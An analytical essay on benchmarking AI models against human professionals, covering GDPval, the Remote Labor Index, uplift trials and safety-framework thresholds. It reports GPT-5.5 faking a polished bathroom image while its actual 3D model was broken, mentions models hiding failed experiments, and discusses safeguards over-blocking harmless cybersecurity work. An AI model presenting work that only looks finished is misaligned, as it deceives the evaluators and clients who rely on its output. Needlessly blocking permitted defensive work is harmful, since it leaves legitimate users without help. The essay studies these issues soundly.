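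Appearance may also sway graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, compared with 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. This is suggestive, but the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so they may have been harder for the model. An experiment on GPT-5 is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. Instructions that mainly told the model to check its layout and formatting raised its win rate by about 5 percentage points. Clients care about layout, so graders were right to consider it, but better formatting doesn't make a model better at analysis.

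### Why winning half the time is not equality

It is tempting to treat a score of 50% as the point at which a model equals a professional. Ties make this too generous. If a share *t* of comparisons are ties, two equally good performers each win (1 − *t*)/2 of the time, so each wins or ties

*(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2*

of the time. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%. An equal performer with the same share of ties would have scored 60.5%, so GPT-5.2's 71% was above equality by about 10 points, not 21. Opus 4.1's 47.6% was correspondingly further below equality than it looks.

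A win rate also ignores the size of each win and loss. Suppose a professional's work always deserves seven marks out of ten. One system scores eight on half of its tasks and six on the rest, while another scores eight on half and one on the rest. Both win exactly half of their comparisons. An employer could replace the professional with the first system and hardly notice a difference, but would soon have to stop using the second.

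Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the work GPT-5 produced when it lost comparisons with human professionals. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, so about 2% of all its work would have been catastrophic. If these errors were independent, someone who used it for 100 tasks would have had an 84% chance of at least one. These figures describe a model from 2025. They don't show that GPT-5 was more dangerous than a human professional, because nobody rated the human work in the same way.

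The tasks also cover only part of each job. OpenAI counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital, and it tested only the digital ones. It excluded tasks that depend on conversation with colleagues, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. A system that won every comparison might therefore still be unable to do much of the job.

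However, the comparison may understate the models' ability relative to typical professionals. OpenAI chose professionals with a record of promotion and recognition, so the median member of each occupation would probably have produced weaker work. The win rate compares the models only with that selected group, so it can't be converted into a percentile of the whole profession.

### The cost of checking

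An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks a model will fail has to check them all. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect on working time. If *M* is the time the model takes, *R* the time an expert needs to review its work, *H* the time a person needs to do the task and *w* the model's win rate, the expected time is

*M + R + (1 − w)H*.

The last term accounts for the expert redoing the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate in this analysis was 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 made the expert only about 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, checking and redoing the work took longer than doing it without the model.

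With GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9% and the same times for generation and review, the total falls to about 175 minutes, or 2.3 times as fast. Most of that time is review, so better work can't save much more unless experts learn when they can safely check less. The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure, which is optimistic for work that looks finished.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI instead ask whether a paying client would accept the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done through the website Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and data analysis. The freelancers reported that the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

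An AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The researchers first tried detailed marking guides but found that work could meet every listed requirement and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

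The best agent passed 2.5% of projects at the launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July, gives 16.1% for Fable 5. The difference is unimportant, because the margin of error with 240 projects is nearly 5 percentage points. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

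Part of the increase came from giving the agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The agents in the July update had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. The newer results are a better estimate of what the models can do, but comparing them with the first results exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

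Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. When nearly every project fails, this is only weak evidence that they share a standard, because two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The same level of agreement will be much stronger evidence as more projects pass.

The Center for AI Safety also tested whether an AI agent could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted the automated judge to match human decisions on earlier models, then applied it to newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and current agents often operate 3D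 software badly. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so evaluators could use it to compare systems but not to decide whether one meets a professional standard.

### Why the two scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 85% of comparisons on one test and in 6% of projects on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance projects |
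| Typical work | Research, writing, office documents | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Standard | An expert prefers the work or calls a tie | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The projects' greater length explains little of the gap. Win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates within its own projects were flat or slightly higher for those that took people longer. An agent may fail to transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks would therefore be a poor guide to this type of work.

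Missing context doesn't explain it either, because both tests supply nearly everything the worker needs, though that is a reason to distrust high scores on both. OpenAI gave GPT-5 prompts that were 42% of the usual length and left out details such as where to find the relevant data. The model did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what it needed. Brand and Burnham think clean instructions are more realistic for freelancers, who often know little about a client's business, than for office workers, who have to find out what their colleagues want. An employee also has to remember decisions from last month, which neither test measures.

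The type of work matters much more. Models are generally weaker at images, sound and 3D objects than at text, and the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. Its low scores therefore aren't evidence that models would fail 94% of a lawyer's or accountant's projects.

The grading standard also matters, because one serious error can make a whole project worthless. An advertisement with a misspelled company name is unusable even if the animation is good, but a grader choosing between two reports may forgive a mistake in the better one. In a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis divides each piece of work into separate criteria and gives no credit for work that contains a significant invented fact. In November 2026, it listed GPT-6.2 Sol with 91.5% on what appear to be individual criteria and 11.1% on complete tasks. If every criterion were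 independent, a task with about 25 of them would produce this gap (0.915²⁵ ≈ 0.11).

Which percentage matters depends on who receives the work. The 91.5% is relevant to a lawyer who will check and correct a draft, but a client who receives the work directly needs the whole task to be right. Brand and Burnham expect that even a perfect score on these benchmarks would change jobs more than replace them, because workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

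### Asking staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague

AI companies sometimes avoid the problem of choosing tasks by asking their own researchers for an overall judgement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report it published with the model in February 2026, describes a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that improvements to the surrounding software and tools could make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Because the model had saturated most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to decide that the model had not reached its threshold for automating AI research.

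Such surveys can cover things that tests omit. A researcher who has used a model every day for weeks will know whether it forgets instructions, hides failed experiments or needs constant supervision. Companies can also repeat a survey quickly when a new model makes their tests obsolete.

However, 16 answers are very few. Even if the staff were a random sample of their colleagues, up to 17% of all staff could have disagreed with them, by the formula used earlier for groups of people (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). A company is also likely to ask people who use the model heavily, who may be unusually enthusiastic about it or unusually aware of its faults. All 16 work for a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

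The wording is a deeper problem, because a "drop-in replacement" might have to attend meetings and choose its own experiments, or only finish the assignments that a manager writes down. The three-month condition requires a forecast about engineering as well as a judgement of the model. "Entry-level" is also ambiguous, since a junior researcher at a leading AI company may be better than a senior one elsewhere. Managers hire juniors partly for what they will be able to do in two years, which a comparison of current output leaves out.

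OpenAI used a set of tasks for a similar purpose when it launched GPT-5.6. The tasks include finding faults in research systems, speeding up code and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% overall, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. These results are easier to reproduce than opinions, but converting 57.9% into a career level would require giving the same tasks to junior and senior researchers. OpenAI also reported that its researchers' average daily use of model output had more than doubled, and rightly warned that usage figures alone do not measure research progress.

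An evaluator could make the surveys more informative by giving the model and several new employees the same assignments for a month, and having managers judge the results without knowing who did the work. The managers would then be comparing the model's work with that of actual junior employees, rather than with their idea of what a junior employee can do.

### Trials that grade the user

Trials with users measure uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do. If *p₁* is the success rate of people with the system and *p₀* that of similar people without it, the uplift is *p₁ − p₀*. A model can score well on its own but provide little uplift if users ask the wrong questions or fail to understand the answers.

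RAND, a US research institute, studied how much chatbots help people solve cybersecurity challenges. The participants were novices and more technical users, some with a background in security. They had up to eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. Most struggled even with this help, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The uplift was not statistically significant, meaning that it couldn't be distinguished from chance, but this doesn't show that it was zero.

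In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that RAND retried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself, using two Claude models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, for a total of under $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They concluded that anyone who can install the agent could now do what technical users had failed to do a year earlier.

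This is strong evidence that the agents could do the work, but in the second study researchers, not novices, operated the agent. Even without giving hints, they may have been better than a beginner at recognising when it was stuck. The models had also improved while changing from chatbots to agents, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. To find out, RAND would need to give some novices a 2026 chatbot and others a 2026 agent.

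The result also changes what an uplift trial measures. Suppose that novices succeed at 2% of challenges alone, specialists succeed at 60%, and an agent succeeds at 95% regardless of who starts it. The uplift is 93 percentage points for novices and 35 for specialists, but both groups end up at 95% because the trial is measuring only the agent. Evaluators would need harder challenges to find out whether specialists can still achieve more with the agent than novices can.

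Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders, which AISI's *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower* also lacked. They add that tests of attack alone don't measure how much the same systems help defenders.

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, measured uplift in the ordinary work of 5,172 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The company did not assign the assistant at random, but its gradual introduction let the economists compare workers who had it with those who were still waiting for it.

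The system dated from 2020 and 2021, so the size of the effect is out of date, but the pattern is still instructive. The gap between novices and experts narrowed because novices did better and experts did worse, so an employer who looked only at the results would have found it harder to tell who was experienced.

### Expert-looking output without expertise

When a person uses an AI system to produce work that looks expert, the work is evidence about the two combined and may show very little about the person. Rousse and Scapini compare the Dreyfus stages to a ladder that people climb through years of practice, and generative AI to an elevator that takes them directly to a higher floor. People who skip the practice may not know how to work at the higher level.

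They distinguish the intuition of the Dreyfus model from judgement and discernment, which normally develop with it. Judgement includes seeing what to do in a particular case and understanding why something is going wrong. Discernment is the part of judgement used to distinguish good work from passable work. A novice who submits an AI system's report may have none of the three, and readers can't tell that from the report.

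Their main example is an accountant they call Maya, who has 15 years' experience at a restaurant chain. Her employer gave her three months to build a live revenue analysis in Power BI, a data tool she had never used. Her first attempts with ChatGPT failed because she pasted in code without knowing what to ask for. She made progress when she asked it to teach her the steps and checked every result against her existing accounts. She still can't program like a trained developer, but she notices when the system returns figures for a whole year instead of the days she asked for.

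Maya's dashboard would therefore mislead an outsider about where her expertise lies. She is a beginner at programming, and her programming is usable because she is an expert at restaurant accounts. Someone without either skill might have produced an equally polished dashboard with the wrong numbers. The case comes from a consulting job that one of the two writers led, so it illustrates the argument but can't show how common such successes are.

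Rousse and Scapini accept that people can learn something from the elevator. One of them describes an eight-year-old daughter who used two AI tools to make a song in an afternoon. She learned to direct the tools and to notice when the lyrics didn't match what she meant, though she did not become a composer. The customer-support study has firmer evidence of learning, because people who had used the assistant still performed better when it stopped working than they had before they received it.

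To separate what people have learned from what they can produce with the system, evaluators can test them again without it. To test their judgement, evaluators can give them several AI-written reports, some with serious errors, and record which ones they reject. A novice with a good system might produce a report as good as an expert's, but be much worse at spotting the flawed reports and unable to start one without the system. An employer who needs someone to supervise the system should care most about how well that person catches errors.

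### Novices and experts in safety frameworks

AI companies' safety frameworks set out which capabilities require stronger safeguards, and several thresholds depend on what type of person the model could help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A "novice" here has a basic technical background in the subject and may know far more about it than an ordinary member of the public.

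These thresholds concern the uplift a model gives its users and do not grade the model itself as a novice or an expert. A model that outscores every biologist on an exam might still be below "High" if beginners couldn't put its answers into practice, while a less knowledgeable model could reach "High" if it was very good at noticing and correcting beginners' mistakes. A trial with people of the specified background is therefore much more direct evidence of whether a model has reached a threshold than exam scores are.

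For AI research, the framework describes "High" by career level instead. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a related threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The thresholds differ in the kind of help they require as well as in seniority, since an assistant can be valuable without being able to do anyone's whole job.

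The "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity doesn't depend on who is using the model. It covers, among other things, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold, partly because experts found that it could break into hardened web browsers when its safeguards were off. In Irregular's tests, the same model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. So even a definition that doesn't mention novices or experts requires evaluators to judge which targets count as well protected.

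### The cost of a wrong grade

If a company wrongly decides that a model can't help novices, it may release the model with weak safeguards. Such a decision can also go out of date quickly. RAND's 2025 trial found no significant uplift, but less than a year later, another RAND study found that an agent could solve all the same challenges.

Blocking too much cybersecurity work also does harm. OpenAI argues that it "creates a security risk of its own" because it stops defenders from testing and repairing their systems while attackers use other models. At launch, GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they would also interfere with some harmless work. OpenAI has a commercial reason to argue against restrictions, but excessive blocking does hinder defenders.

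The right level of caution depends on the relative size of these costs. If *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *C* the cost of missing it and *K* the cost of restricting a harmless model, restriction is the better choice when

*pC > (1 − p)K*, or *p > K/(K + C)*.

If missing the capability would do 20 times as much harm as restricting the model unnecessarily, the company should restrict the model once the probability that it has the capability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If the two errors would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. A finding that a model "probably" can't help novices could therefore justify release in the second case but not in the first.

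An overly generous grade may cost an employer more than an overly harsh one. A company that replaces its junior staff with a system that only looks capable will have to fix the errors, and may have nobody left who is learning to notice them. Rousse and Scapini cite early evidence that hiring in work exposed to AI is already slowing most at entry level, although researchers dispute the cause. They recommend protected jobs in which beginners use AI under supervision and learn to answer for the results. An overly harsh grade mainly means paying people for work that a system could have done. The employer can correct that by testing the system again a few months later, which is much quicker than replacing a generation of trainees.
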